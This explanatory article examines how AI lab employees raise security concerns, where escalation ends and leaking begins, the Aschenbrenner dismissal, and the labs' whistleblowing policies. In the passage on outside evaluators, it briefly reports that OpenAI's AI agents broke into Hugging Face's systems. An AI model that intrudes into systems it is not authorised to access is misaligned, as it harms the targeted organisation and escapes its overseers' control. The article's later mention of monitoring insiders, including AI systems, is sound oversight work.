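# Security warnings at AI labs: internal memos, disclosure to the board, and discipline for leaking

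## What is the difference between escalating a security concern and leaking?

A security warning at an AI company is an employee's report that the company's models, research or plans are so poorly protected that someone could steal, copy or tamper with them. *Escalation* means taking that concern to someone inside the company with more authority to act on it. *Leaking* means giving confidential company information to someone the company has not authorised to have it, whatever the motive. AI companies encourage escalation and dismiss people for leaking, although an employee could do either with the same facts, and sometimes with the same document.

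OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. It says employees may raise concerns, but confidentiality agreements forbid current and former employees to reveal trade secrets unless the law protects the disclosure. It adds that other companies in the industry make the same distinction.

### Who can receive a warning

In order of distance from the employee, the possible recipients are:

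| Recipient | What the recipient can do | How a company usually regards it |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Fix the problem or pass it up | Ordinary work |
| Security team | Check the weakness and close it | Ordinary work |
| Hotline or HR | Record the concern and route it, often without a name | An approved channel |
| Executive | Move money and staff, delay a launch | Escalation |
| Board member | Question or overrule the executives | Inside the company, but past its management |
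| Authorised third-party evaluator | Examine the claim independently | Permitted within agreed limits |
| Unauthorised outside expert | Judge the claim and give advice | A leak |
| Regulator | Investigate, sometimes with legal force | Outside the company, but often lawful |
| Press | Publish | A leak, with narrow legal exceptions |

Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the internal recipients for concerns include managers, the Compliance and Legal departments, HR, security investigators and an anonymous "Integrity Line". Compliance can refer a safety concern to the Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that oversees safety and security decisions. An employee who instead gives information directly to one or more directors is making a *board disclosure*.

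A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that a company allows to examine its models or incidents. One example is METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do and how they behave. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of the AI firm Hugging Face. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that OpenAI then let METR's staff work from its offices for six days, together with a contractor from another safety group, Redwood Research. Talking to METR about the break-in was therefore part of somebody's job, while the same conversation with an evaluator who had no agreement with OpenAI could have been a leak.

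So how close someone is to the company is a poor guide to whether employees may take a concern to them. OpenAI tells employees that they may go to regulators, the police or Congress at any time without telling the company first. A friendly academic who knows many of the staff is closer to the company than a regulator is, but is still a third party like any other.

### How a company judges a disclosure

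How a company treats a disclosure depends on who received it, what it contained, which channel the employee used, and whether the company had authorised it. An employee can break the rules by getting just one of these wrong. OpenAI's list of misconduct covers all four. It includes "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" (recipient and authorisation), mishandling restricted data (content), and setting up unauthorised communication channels or taking documents outside the company's IT system (channel). Under that wording, an accurate warning to the right executive could still be misconduct if the employee attached an internal document and sent it from a private email account.

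Authorisation is usually the hardest of the four to establish from outside, because someone allowed to talk to an organisation may not be allowed to discuss every subject with it. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, says that talking to METR was his job, while OpenAI refers to a "significant breach of trust" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026).

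The four features do not include the warning's accuracy or the employee's motive. Both can matter a good deal to a court or to public opinion, but accuracy and sincerity do not keep a disclosure from being a leak under company rules.

The law can protect an employee's report even if the company calls it a leak. A *protected disclosure* is a report for which the law forbids the employer to punish the employee, and *retaliation* is punishing the employee for making one. A *pretext* is a stated reason for discipline that conceals the real one. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), an opinion piece that argues for stronger protection, points out that most US state laws cover only reports of legal violations, while many of the AI risks that worry employees break no law. Employees and companies can also disagree about the real reason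 for a dismissal. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, which he denies, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. *OpenAI #8*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, relays his claim that the company gave a security memo as the reason it fired him rather than warning him.

### What the companies are guarding

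"Sensitive information" is whatever a company's policy restricts. At an AI company, the most valuable item is usually the *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a security report from the company that makes the Claude models, explains why stealing weights is worse than ordinary commercial theft. A thief could use the model indefinitely on outside machines, without Anthropic's monitoring or safeguards, including for help with weapons.

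Companies also guard the *model architecture* (the internal design of a model), their research methods, their plans and the weaknesses in their own security. The enormous file size of a large model's weights helps protect them. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, so a thief would need a long time and would probably trip an alarm. Such a limit can't stop someone from describing an architecture or a training method in conversation, so companies rely on rules about who may talk to whom.

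The threat of theft is real, though the evidence is firmer for theft by individuals than by states. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential material to a personal cloud account in May 2022 while secretly working with two technology companies in Beijing. He took more than 2,000 pages on chips, networking and the software that joins thousands of chips into one machine. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China* (2026), he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying Google's technology. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he had an intern use his badge to make it seem he was at the office while he pitched his own venture in China.

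A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew his actions would benefit the Chinese government. He upheld the theft convictions and in September sentenced Ding to one day short of a year in prison. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing and that the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network. The case still establishes that an insider took AI secrets with a competing business in mind.

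In October 2026, US prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. CNA's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says* reports that OpenAI found a thumb-sized device concealed in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The company dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. If the charge is true, the recorder was meant to capture what executives said to each other.

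### Insider-risk teams and need-to-know access

A company that worries about people like Ding has to watch its own staff. Insider-risk teams look for signs that someone is misusing legitimate access, such as unusual downloads or files moving to a personal account. OpenAI has advertised for people to do this work. Futurism found that an advertisement for an "insider risk investigator" had been online since at least mid-January 2024. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response*, an undated advertisement with a salary of $266,000 to $385,000, is for someone who will automate the detection of access abuse and intellectual property theft and supply evidence for investigations with HR and Legal. Its *Secure Manufacturing and Stealth Investigator* is for a specialist who looks for early signs of "leakage, or insider activity" around sensitive programmes.

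Investigators who look for spies also look for leakers, which affects anyone with a security warning to raise. An employee who copies a document to show to a trusted expert can leave much the same trace in the logs as one who copies it to sell. Monitoring will probably become more thorough. By January 2027, Anthropic aims to keep comprehensive records of its critical development work and to have AI search them for concerning behaviour by insiders, including its own AI systems.

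The other main defence is to share information with fewer people. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) summarises a Financial Times article, based on unnamed people close to OpenAI, about stricter control of information and closer vetting of staff. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* draws on the same article to describe a rule called "information tenting", under which employees need specific clearance to work on a project. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, only cleared colleagues could discuss it. Anthropic applies a similar idea to model weights. An employee who needs access must use a physical security key, state a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission then expires automatically.

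Under need-to-know rules, even a colleague at the next desk can be an unauthorised recipient. An employee with a security concern may find that the person she would normally ask isn't cleared for the project, or she may not have enough access to the system to tell whether the weakness is real.

Anthropic's 2025 report also shows the limits of such controls. It covered "basic" insiders, meaning employees without access to the systems that process weights. It excluded employees who have that access or can request it, as well as insiders recruited by a state. It also excluded state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, because the company expected the models then at issue to add little to what those programmes could already do. Anthropic promised further work on insiders. But both employees and attackers can learn from that passage roughly where the defences stop.

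### Why a good warning is itself sensitive

The central difficulty is that the more persuasive a security warning is, the more it would help an attacker. An employee who writes "our security is poor" gives nobody a reason to act. To persuade, she has to name the system, explain how someone could get in and estimate what they could take, which is most of what an attacker would need to plan a theft. A live test would be more convincing still, but if she runs one without approval, the security team will see somebody bypassing access controls.

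Companies also have to decide who should see security details when they write about themselves. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap that includes its security goals, but it removes some passages from the public version, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. All full-time employees, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company receive the complete text.

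Outsiders who find a security flaw have an established way to report it. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists "bug bounty" programmes, which pay people who find flaws, and a reporting form for security researchers. The finder tells the company, and the details go to the people who can fix the flaw. This process is much less help to an employee who has already told the company and believes that nobody is fixing the problem.

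Suppose an engineer at an AI company discovers that 200 employees can download the weights of its newest model without a second person's approval, and that the alarm for large transfers does not cover one backup server. She writes a two-page memo that names the server, explains how a thief could use it and proposes a fix that would take two engineers a month.

The employee first sends the memo to her manager through the company's document system, which is an ordinary part of her work. He is responsible for the server and has clearance for it, so she can and should include every detail. If he forwards the memo to a mailing list of 300 people, he may break the need-to-know rules himself, even though nothing has left the company.

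Two months later the server is unchanged, and she sends the memo to a **director**, a member of the board. The director still has duties to the company, but she has gone around the managers responsible for the problem. She considers this oversight, but they may consider it disloyal. A director has little use for the server's name and needs to know how serious the risk is, how long management has known and what the repair would cost. How she sends the memo now matters more, because directors often work elsewhere and may use email accounts that the company does not control.

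Next she sends the memo to an outside expert on computer security, hoping that an independent opinion will move the board. If the company has hired him to examine how it protects its weights, she may still be within the rules. If it hasn't, this is a leak, even if he is discreet and agrees with her. Deleting the server's name and the method would make the memo much less dangerous, but it would still reveal that the company's weights are easy to copy, and the expert would have less information for judging whether she is right.

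Finally she gives it to a **reporter**. Nobody can now limit who learns of the weakness. A careful newspaper would leave out the technical detail, but an editor makes that decision, and thieves could learn which company to try from the headline alone. Publicity may also get the server repaired. Under company rules, this is the clearest leak of the four. But according to OpenAI's own summary of the European Union's rules, an employee who goes to the media can be protected if an earlier report brought no appropriate action in time, or if she reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent danger.

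## Why did OpenAI warn and then dismiss Leopold Aschenbrenner?

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 and told its employees he had leaked information. He worked on the superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up in 2023 to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. He says the "leak" was a harmless document he had shown to three outside researchers. He also says OpenAI fired him instead of only warning him because it had already warned him once, for sending board members a memo about weak security. OpenAI says his security concerns did not lead to his departure.

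Most of the detail comes from Aschenbrenner himself, in an interval interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in June 2024 as *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. Patel introduced him as a friend, and nobody from OpenAI took part. Aschenbrenner released a series of essays the same day and was launching an investment firm, so he had a reason to want to impress listeners. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*, a Fortune profile (Goldman, 2025), reports that some former colleagues suspected him of preparing these ventures while he still worked at OpenAI. He declined to comment for the profile, and the 2024 interview remains his fullest account.

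On the other hand, Aschenbrenner says he turned down shares worth close to a million dollars because accepting them meant signing a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI had dismissed him just before his "cliff", the date when a new employee first becomes entitled to company shares, but he says it offered him the shares anyway. His refusal makes it more likely that he believes what he says, but it is weaker evidence that he is right about OpenAI's reasons, since he could know only what people at the company told him.

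### Two documents that press accounts confuse

Aschenbrenner describes two documents from 2023. One was a memo about OpenAI's security at the time. The other contained ideas about what the company would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence.

| | Security memo | Brainstorming document |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Theft of model weights and algorithmic secrets by foreign actors | Future preparedness, safety and security measures |
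| Recipients | A few colleagues and a couple of leaders, then a couple of board members | Three researchers outside OpenAI |
| Type of disclosure | Escalation, then board disclosure | A leak, if OpenAI had not authorised it |
| OpenAI's response, as he tells it | A formal HR warning | Dismissal, with the earlier warning counted against him |

Journalists who summarised the interview gave different accounts of the dismissal. Transformer's headline, *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, referred to the memo, while NDTV reported that sharing the brainstorming document had led to the dismissal. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) said that Aschenbrenner had allegedly leaked information to journalists, citing The Information. Neither Aschenbrenner's account nor OpenAI's public replies mention journalists.

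During the interview, Patel confused the two documents and suggested that OpenAI had treated the memo as part of the leak, as if the board were an outside party. Aschenbrenner corrected him, saying that the leak allegation concerned only the document he had shared for feedback and that the memo was a separate issue OpenAI also cited.

### The memo and the HR warning

Aschenbrenner says he argued in the memo that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. Algorithmic secrets are the methods for building a model, and a thief who learns them can train a similar one without copying any weights.

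He first gave the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of senior people, who he says mostly found it helpful. A few weeks later, OpenAI suffered what he calls a major security incident, and he shared the memo with a couple of board members. Within days he learned that leadership was "very unhappy" about this. He says the directors had "apparently" hassled the executives about security, which suggests that he heard about the directors' reaction second-hand.

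HR then gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board. On this account, the problem was who received the memo, since it had caused no trouble when he shared it only with colleagues and managers. Patel suggested in OpenAI's defence that Aschenbrenner had gone outside the regular chain of command, but found it odd that HR would object to an employee giving relevant information to the people who are supposed to keep the company to its mission.

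Aschenbrenner also says that the HR representative called worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party racist and unconstructive. HR may have taken his warning about Chinese spies as a slur on Chinese colleagues. OpenAI has legal reasons to be careful here, because federal and California law prohibit it from turning people away over their nationality. Aschenbrenner concedes that he probably wasn't at his "most diplomatic". Being warned about how he had written of China would be quite different from being warned about going to the board, and outsiders would need the text of the warning to tell which one OpenAI gave him.

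Aschenbrenner's broader complaint was that OpenAI put too little money and effort into security. He says that when he raised security problems, people told him security was the company's top priority, but that the company did not put security first when basic measures required serious resources or trade-offs. OpenAI's head of security, Matt Knight, told the New York Times that the company had started investing in security years before it released ChatGPT. Both accounts could be true, since a company can spend a good deal on security and still spend too little to stop a foreign intelligence service.

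### The 2023 intrusion

In July 2024, the New York Times revealed a break-in at OpenAI that looked like the incident Aschenbrenner had mentioned. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024) reprints the fuller version of the report, which relies on two unnamed people familiar with the incident. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI.

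OpenAI executives told employees about the break-in at an all-hands meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. They decided against telling the public because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. They took the intruder for a private person and knew of no link to another state, so they saw no danger to the country's security. OpenAI did not report the break-in to the FBI or to any other police body. After hearing the news, some employees feared that China or another adversary could steal OpenAI's technology, and were unsure how seriously the company took security.

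The Times reported that Aschenbrenner sent his memo to the board after this breach and had alluded to the breach in the podcast. Morris went further and wrote that the breach led Aschenbrenner to send the memo. There are good reasons to doubt this. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Times that the company had dealt with the incident and shared it with the board "before he joined the company". Aschenbrenner, however, says he wrote the memo and circulated it inside OpenAI while he was an employee, a few weeks before the incident he describes. The two statements can't be about the same event.

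The vesting schedule of his shares also suggests that he joined OpenAI after the early-2023 intrusion. Companies commonly make employees wait one year before their first shares vest. If OpenAI did so, Aschenbrenner, who was just short of that mark in April 2024, had joined no earlier than April 2023, when executives told the staff about the hacker.

Patel's transcript now has a footnote at the words "major security incident", correcting an earlier link that led to something other than the incident Aschenbrenner meant. The footnote doesn't identify what the link led to or which incident he meant.

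So Aschenbrenner was probably talking about a different incident, which he has not named. If that's right, Bourgeois's remark about timing was a reply to a claim he never made, and she neither confirmed nor denied a second serious incident in 2023. Or he may have misremembered the order of events. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a shorter version of the Times report, leaves out both the line about informing the board and Bourgeois's remark about timing, so its readers had little chance of noticing the problem.

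Even if the intrusion had nothing to do with the memo, it is some evidence that Aschenbrenner's worry was reasonable. An outsider obtained design details from employees' conversations without accessing any weights, and the theft of such details is one of the two kinds he says he warned about. How much harm such a theft could do was less clear. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told the Times in June 2024 that her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful in someone else's hands. But Aschenbrenner was mostly worried about the much more capable systems he expected within a few years, and a company that waits for those systems before improving its security may act too late.

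### The investigation and the dismissal

In the spring of 2024, OpenAI called Aschenbrenner in to talk with a lawyer, a conversation that he says "quickly turned adversarial". The lawyer asked for his views on AI progress, how secure AGI would need to be, and whether the government should be involved in it. The lawyer also asked whether he and the superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing during "the OpenAI board events".

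In November 2023, OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive and then took him back within days. Most employees signed a letter demanding that the directors resign. Aschenbrenner did not, despite what he describes as pressure to sign. He thought the board should probably resign because it had lost the employees' trust, but he objected that the letter did not call for an independent board to replace it.

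After Aschenbrenner's talk with the lawyer, OpenAI spoke to a couple of his colleagues and dismissed him. The company had also searched all the digital records of his time there, which he says is how it found the leak. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, citing The Information, also reports that an internal investigation came before the dismissal.

If Aschenbrenner has the order right, OpenAI started investigating him before it knew about the brainstorming document. Why it did so is unclear. The company may have wanted a reason to dismiss him, or it may have been looking for the source of another leak and found this one.

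Aschenbrenner says that he wrote the brainstorming document a couple of months after OpenAI announced the superalignment team, and that employees often shared safety ideas with outside researchers at the time. Before sending it, he checked it for sensitive information and removed a reference to a future computing cluster. The document linked to some internal slides, but the outside researchers could not open them. When he pressed OpenAI to say what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness.

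Aschenbrenner replied that OpenAI had already published a four-year planning horizon when it announced the superalignment team, and that Altman said such things in public all the time. Four years from 2023 is 2027, so the dates agree. Transformer places the horizon in a "Preparedness document", but in the interview Aschenbrenner attributes it to the team's announcement.

However, a public target for solving a research problem differs a little from an internal statement about when the company should plan for AGI. The words about preparedness are also ambiguous. If they meant that OpenAI had set no timelines for its safety preparations, the outside researchers learned of a weakness that the company might have preferred to keep private. Still, a competitor or foreign government would have gained very little from the passage as Aschenbrenner describes it.

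By Aschenbrenner's account, OpenAI had other complaints. It said he had been unforthcoming because he did not at first remember which researchers had received the document. He says he had spent a single day on it more than six months earlier and had shared it openly, as a Google Doc, from his work account. OpenAI also disliked how he engaged on policy. It cited a private message he had sent to a friendly colleague five or six months earlier, and conversations in which he told outside researchers, one of them at a think tank, that he expected AGI to become a government project.

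Finally, the company brought up the memo. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him "this is a firing and not a warning" because of it. When Patel asked whether the reason was that he had shared the memo with the board, Aschenbrenner said it was the warning he had received for doing so.

### What OpenAI has said

OpenAI did not respond when Transformer asked for comment in June 2024. More than a week after the interview, thezvi noted that the company had still not replied. He cautioned that readers had only Aschenbrenner's side and could not know what it left out.

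Bourgeois gave the company's fullest reply to the Times in July. She said that OpenAI appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". She said the company shared his commitment to building safe AGI but disagreed with many of the claims he had since made about its work, including his descriptions of its security and, in particular, of the early-2023 intrusion. According to Goldman's slightly broader summary, OpenAI denies that the concerns he raised with the board led to his separation and also disputes his account of how he came to leave.

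In October 2026, while defending the company's dismissal of three other safety researchers, OpenAI's research leaders wrote, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns." That claim, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, would also cover Aschenbrenner.

OpenAI does not mention the HR warning in any of these replies. Its denials may also be narrower than they sound, because OpenAI could sincerely believe it dismissed Aschenbrenner for how he handled information and not for his opinions about security, even if the earlier warning counted against him. OpenAI would contradict him much more directly by saying the warning played no part in the decision.

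### Was it the memo or the outside sharing?

Sources other than Aschenbrenner confirm only an outline of what happened. The Information reported the dismissal and the allegation of leaking in April 2024, citing one person with knowledge of the situation. The Times reported that he sent a memo to the board, and OpenAI acknowledges that he raised security concerns.

Aschenbrenner is the only source for the other details. These include the language of the memo, the later security incident, the directors' complaints to management, the HR warning and the remark about racism. They also include the lawyer's questions, the order of the search and the discovery, the redactions, the passage OpenAI called confidential, and what the company told him when it dismissed him. OpenAI had obvious reasons to deny the HR warning if it never happened, so its silence on that point slightly supports his account.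 But companies often refuse to discuss personnel matters even when the facts would help them.

The argument that OpenAI really dismissed Aschenbrenner over the memo depends mostly on what he says the company told him at the end. If OpenAI did tell him that the memo turned a warning into a dismissal, then the memo was a necessary part of the decision. The surrounding details fit this reading, and could easily mean that OpenAI was looking for a pretext. It asked him about loyalty, searched his files before it had found a leak, and then relied on an old document that contained little secret information.

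Some facts fit poorly with the view that OpenAI dismissed him over the memo. Months seem to have passed between his going to the board and his dismissal, and OpenAI probably promoted him in between. He says that the promotion came just a few months before he was dismissed, and that Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, supported it by calling him "amazing". Managers who wanted him gone over the memo would probably not have promoted him. But Sutskever was his ally, so the promotion is weak evidence of what Altman or HR thought.

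The argument that OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner for sharing a document starts with his admission that he gave an internal one to three people outside the company. He doesn't claim that anyone approved it. He decided for himself what was sensitive, and an employer may reasonably want someone other than the author to make that judgement. He took care to remove the reference to the cluster, but this also shows he knew the original contained things outsiders should not see. An investigator would also be suspicious of an employee who could not say where the document had gone.

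This reading does not easily explain why the punishment was so severe. If researchers at OpenAI regularly sent safety ideas to outsiders, the company dismissed Aschenbrenner for something it tolerated in others, unless his document was unusual. He says he has discussed the case with a few dozen former colleagues and that all of them thought the decision "insane". He does not name them, and people who talk to a dismissed colleague tend to take his side.

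Both explanations can be true on Aschenbrenner's own account, in which OpenAI warned him for the memo, would have only warned him for the document, and dismissed him because there were two offences. Employers often treat a second offence more harshly, and can do so in good faith. But his first offence was telling directors about a security problem. If OpenAI counted that warning against him when it decided to dismiss him, the dismissal was partly a punishment for the board disclosure.

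The order of events also matters. If Aschenbrenner sent the brainstorming document to outsiders after the HR warning, OpenAI could say that he had ignored the warning. If he sent it before, OpenAI was combining two acts that both came before the warning, and he had never had the chance to change his behaviour. Goldman calls the memo "earlier", but Aschenbrenner dates both documents only to 2023, so the order remains unclear.

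Company politics may have mattered more than either document. The Information described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever, who had taken part in the failed effort to force Altman out, and noted that the dismissals came shortly after Altman regained his board seat in March 2024. Aschenbrenner has called his dismissal politically motivated. He had pressed the leadership to keep its public commitments and questioned whether OpenAI should build its infrastructure with authoritarian governments. He says OpenAI could reasonably have told him that it no longer trusted him to follow the company line and parted with him for that reason.

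Colleagues' recollections make this kind of friction plausible. A current OpenAI researcher told Goldman that Aschenbrenner was willing to anger his superiors "to a degree I found alarming", and a former employee called him "a bit abrasive". Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI at the same time, admired this forcefulness. Aschenbrenner had taken up Aaronson's neglected proposal to mark ChatGPT's output as machine-written and offered to push it through.

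Goldman also reports an alleged disclosure by Aschenbrenner, but states that it had nothing to do with his dismissal. Several researchers described a holiday party at which he told Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, how many GPUs (the chips that train AI models) OpenAI had. Two people said they had overheard the remark. Aschenbrenner and Wang both deny that the exchange took place.

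Most plausibly, Aschenbrenner's sharing of material outside the company gave OpenAI grounds to dismiss him, and the earlier warning and a loss of trust made it unwilling to overlook the sharing. This account fits everything Aschenbrenner reports and most of what OpenAI has said. It would be wrong if he has misreported the final conversation, which only he has described publicly in any detail.

OpenAI dismissed a second researcher, Pavel Izmailov, at the same time, also for alleged leaking. The Information said it was not clear what either man had leaked. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* relays that Izmailov worked on AI reasoning and had been part of the safety team for a time. None of these reports connects him with the memo or the brainstorming document. If he had shared similar material and had never complained about security, his dismissal would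 suggest that OpenAI was enforcing a general rule. But what he shared, and with whom, is unknown, so his case can't help explain why OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner.

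## What do the labs' own rules let employees say, and to whom?

OpenAI's written rules are fairly clear about what employees may tell managers, regulators and the press, but much less clear about what they may tell directors and outside evaluators. OpenAI wrote most of its current rules after a 2024 scandal over what it asked departing employees to sign. Anthropic has published rules for one kind of concern. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published no full policy by January 2026.

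### The exit agreements and the complaint to the SEC

Aschenbrenner gave up his shares in April 2024 because he would not sign an agreement. In May, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had given other departing employees a similar choice. They could sign a strict promise not to disparage the company, or risk losing their vested equity (shares they had already earned). Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* reports that Sam Altman said the provision embarrassed him and that OpenAI had removed it from its recent exit documents. OpenAI also wrote to former employees to release them from the promise, though Engadget could not tell in June whether it still bound some people.

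OpenAI's exit agreements went well beyond protecting trade secrets because they included a promise not to disparage the company. Someone who has agreed only to keep secrets can still say in public that OpenAI spends too little on security, provided she gives no details, but a non-disparagement promise makes even that risky.

In July 2024, whistleblowers complained about a different restriction to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets, which pays rewards for useful tips. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* summarises a Washington Post report on their letter. They said that OpenAI's employment, nondisclosure and severance agreements could have led to penalties for workers who took concerns to federal regulators. They also said that the agreements violated federal law by making workers give up their right to a whistleblower's reward. The PYMNTS headline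 makes the stronger claim that OpenAI barred employees from talking to regulators, but the article describes a complaint about contract terms and what they could have led to, and names no employee whom OpenAI penalised.

OpenAI's current policy names the SEC among the outside authorities that employees may approach without telling the company first.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

Between the Vox report and the SEC complaint, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They included Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI after losing confidence that it would build AGI responsibly. The AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. The signatories argued that governments did not yet oversee AI companies effectively, so employees were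 among the few people who could hold the companies to account. They said confidentiality agreements barred employees from voicing their concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them.

They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not forbid criticism over risks, or take away benefits that the critic has already earned.
2. It will set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
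3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which employees can discuss risks publicly as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Engadget summarizes the last principle as a promise not to punish employees for voicing safety concerns. This summary is much less controversial than the principle itself because it omits the part about confidential information.

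Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected publicly to the demand about confidential information. He argued that it would in effect let safety staff disclose secrets on their own judgement, and that such disclosures from a leading AI lab can be dangerous even when the employee means well. He thought it would have been enough to ask for the freedom to discuss risks without revealing confidential information. He also expected product teams to stop including safety staff in sensitive discussions if those staff might later make them public.

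In the letter, the signatories accepted that employees should not release confidential information unnecessarily. They agreed that once a company had an adequate anonymous process for raising concerns with its board, regulators and an independent organisation, employees should use it first. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go to the public.

This answer doesn't settle Achiam's objection, because somebody has to decide whether the process is adequate and whether it has failed. An employee who decides for herself is again disclosing secrets on her own judgement, but leaving the decision to the company would give her little protection in the cases that worried the signatories. Their second principle offered a solution, since an independent organisation could hear the secret and judge the warning without telling the public. The later disputes over outside evaluators are largely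 about whether AI companies will allow such independent review.

Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that OpenAI responded to the letter by pointing to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI introduced the hotline in April 2024, so Aschenbrenner could not have used it for his memo the previous year. Neither the hotline nor the committee was independent of the company in the sense the signatories meant.

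### The written policies

OpenAI published its reporting policy in October 2024. In that three-page first version, OpenAI (2024) told staff they had a responsibility to speak up about suspected misconduct. The current version, dated January 2026, is 13 pages long and has a separate category for AI safety concerns.

OpenAI was still the only leading AI company with a public whistleblowing policy in July 2025, when the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI, 2025) called on the others to publish theirs. AIWI is a nonprofit that supports employees who want to raise concerns, so it is an advocate as well as a reviewer. In December 2025, Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy covering breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its commitments on managing serious risks from its models. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) notes that Anthropic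 handles other kinds of wrongdoing under policies it has not made public.

A month later, AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) still listed xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as companies that had not published their policies. xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that it has a policy but keeps it private. Asked why in an earlier round of the survey, xAI answered that the policy applies only to its employees. But those employees might want independent advice on the policy before they rely on it, and people considering a job at xAI might want to read it.

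| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the policy public? | Yes | In part | NOT PUBLIC |
| Which concerns qualify | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Not public |
| Channels | Managers, HR, Legal, Compliance, security investigators, Integrity Line | A reporting tool called NAVEX | Not public |
| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes | Not public |
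| Direct contact with the board | Lists no director as a recipient; Compliance can refer a concern to a board committee | Sends reports to a company officer | Not public |
| Who looks into a report | Investigators for misconduct; Compliance and subject experts for safety concerns | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer | Not public |
| Promise against retaliation | Forbids it, on pain of discipline up to dismissal | Treats these reports as legally protected | Not public |

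Anthropic has other reporting rules besides this policy. The Future of Life Institute says Anthropic lists three main channels for safety concerns on its website and gave the institute further details about confidentiality, outside reporting and retaliation. Outsiders can't compare those details with OpenAI's wording while the underlying policies are private.

### How the policies treat a warning about security

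OpenAI's current policy (2026) handles misconduct and AI safety concerns quite differently, and a warning about weak security could fall under either.

Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, or creating a workplace health and safety risk. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the report to a team, whose investigator collects documents and interviews the people involved. The employee who made the report gets an update within 30 days, unless there are special circumstances. For some complaints, including retaliation, the company may check in with the employee again 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

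OpenAI defines an AI safety concern as a good-faith worry that its products or models could harm customers, third parties or society. It prefers staff to raise these concerns in ordinary discussions. If that doesn't work, they can go to Compliance or use the anonymous line, which Compliance also runs. Compliance and subject experts then review whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. The reviewers may conclude that the company has made a business decision with the appropriate people involved, or they may take the concern to senior leadership, an internal safety advisory group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

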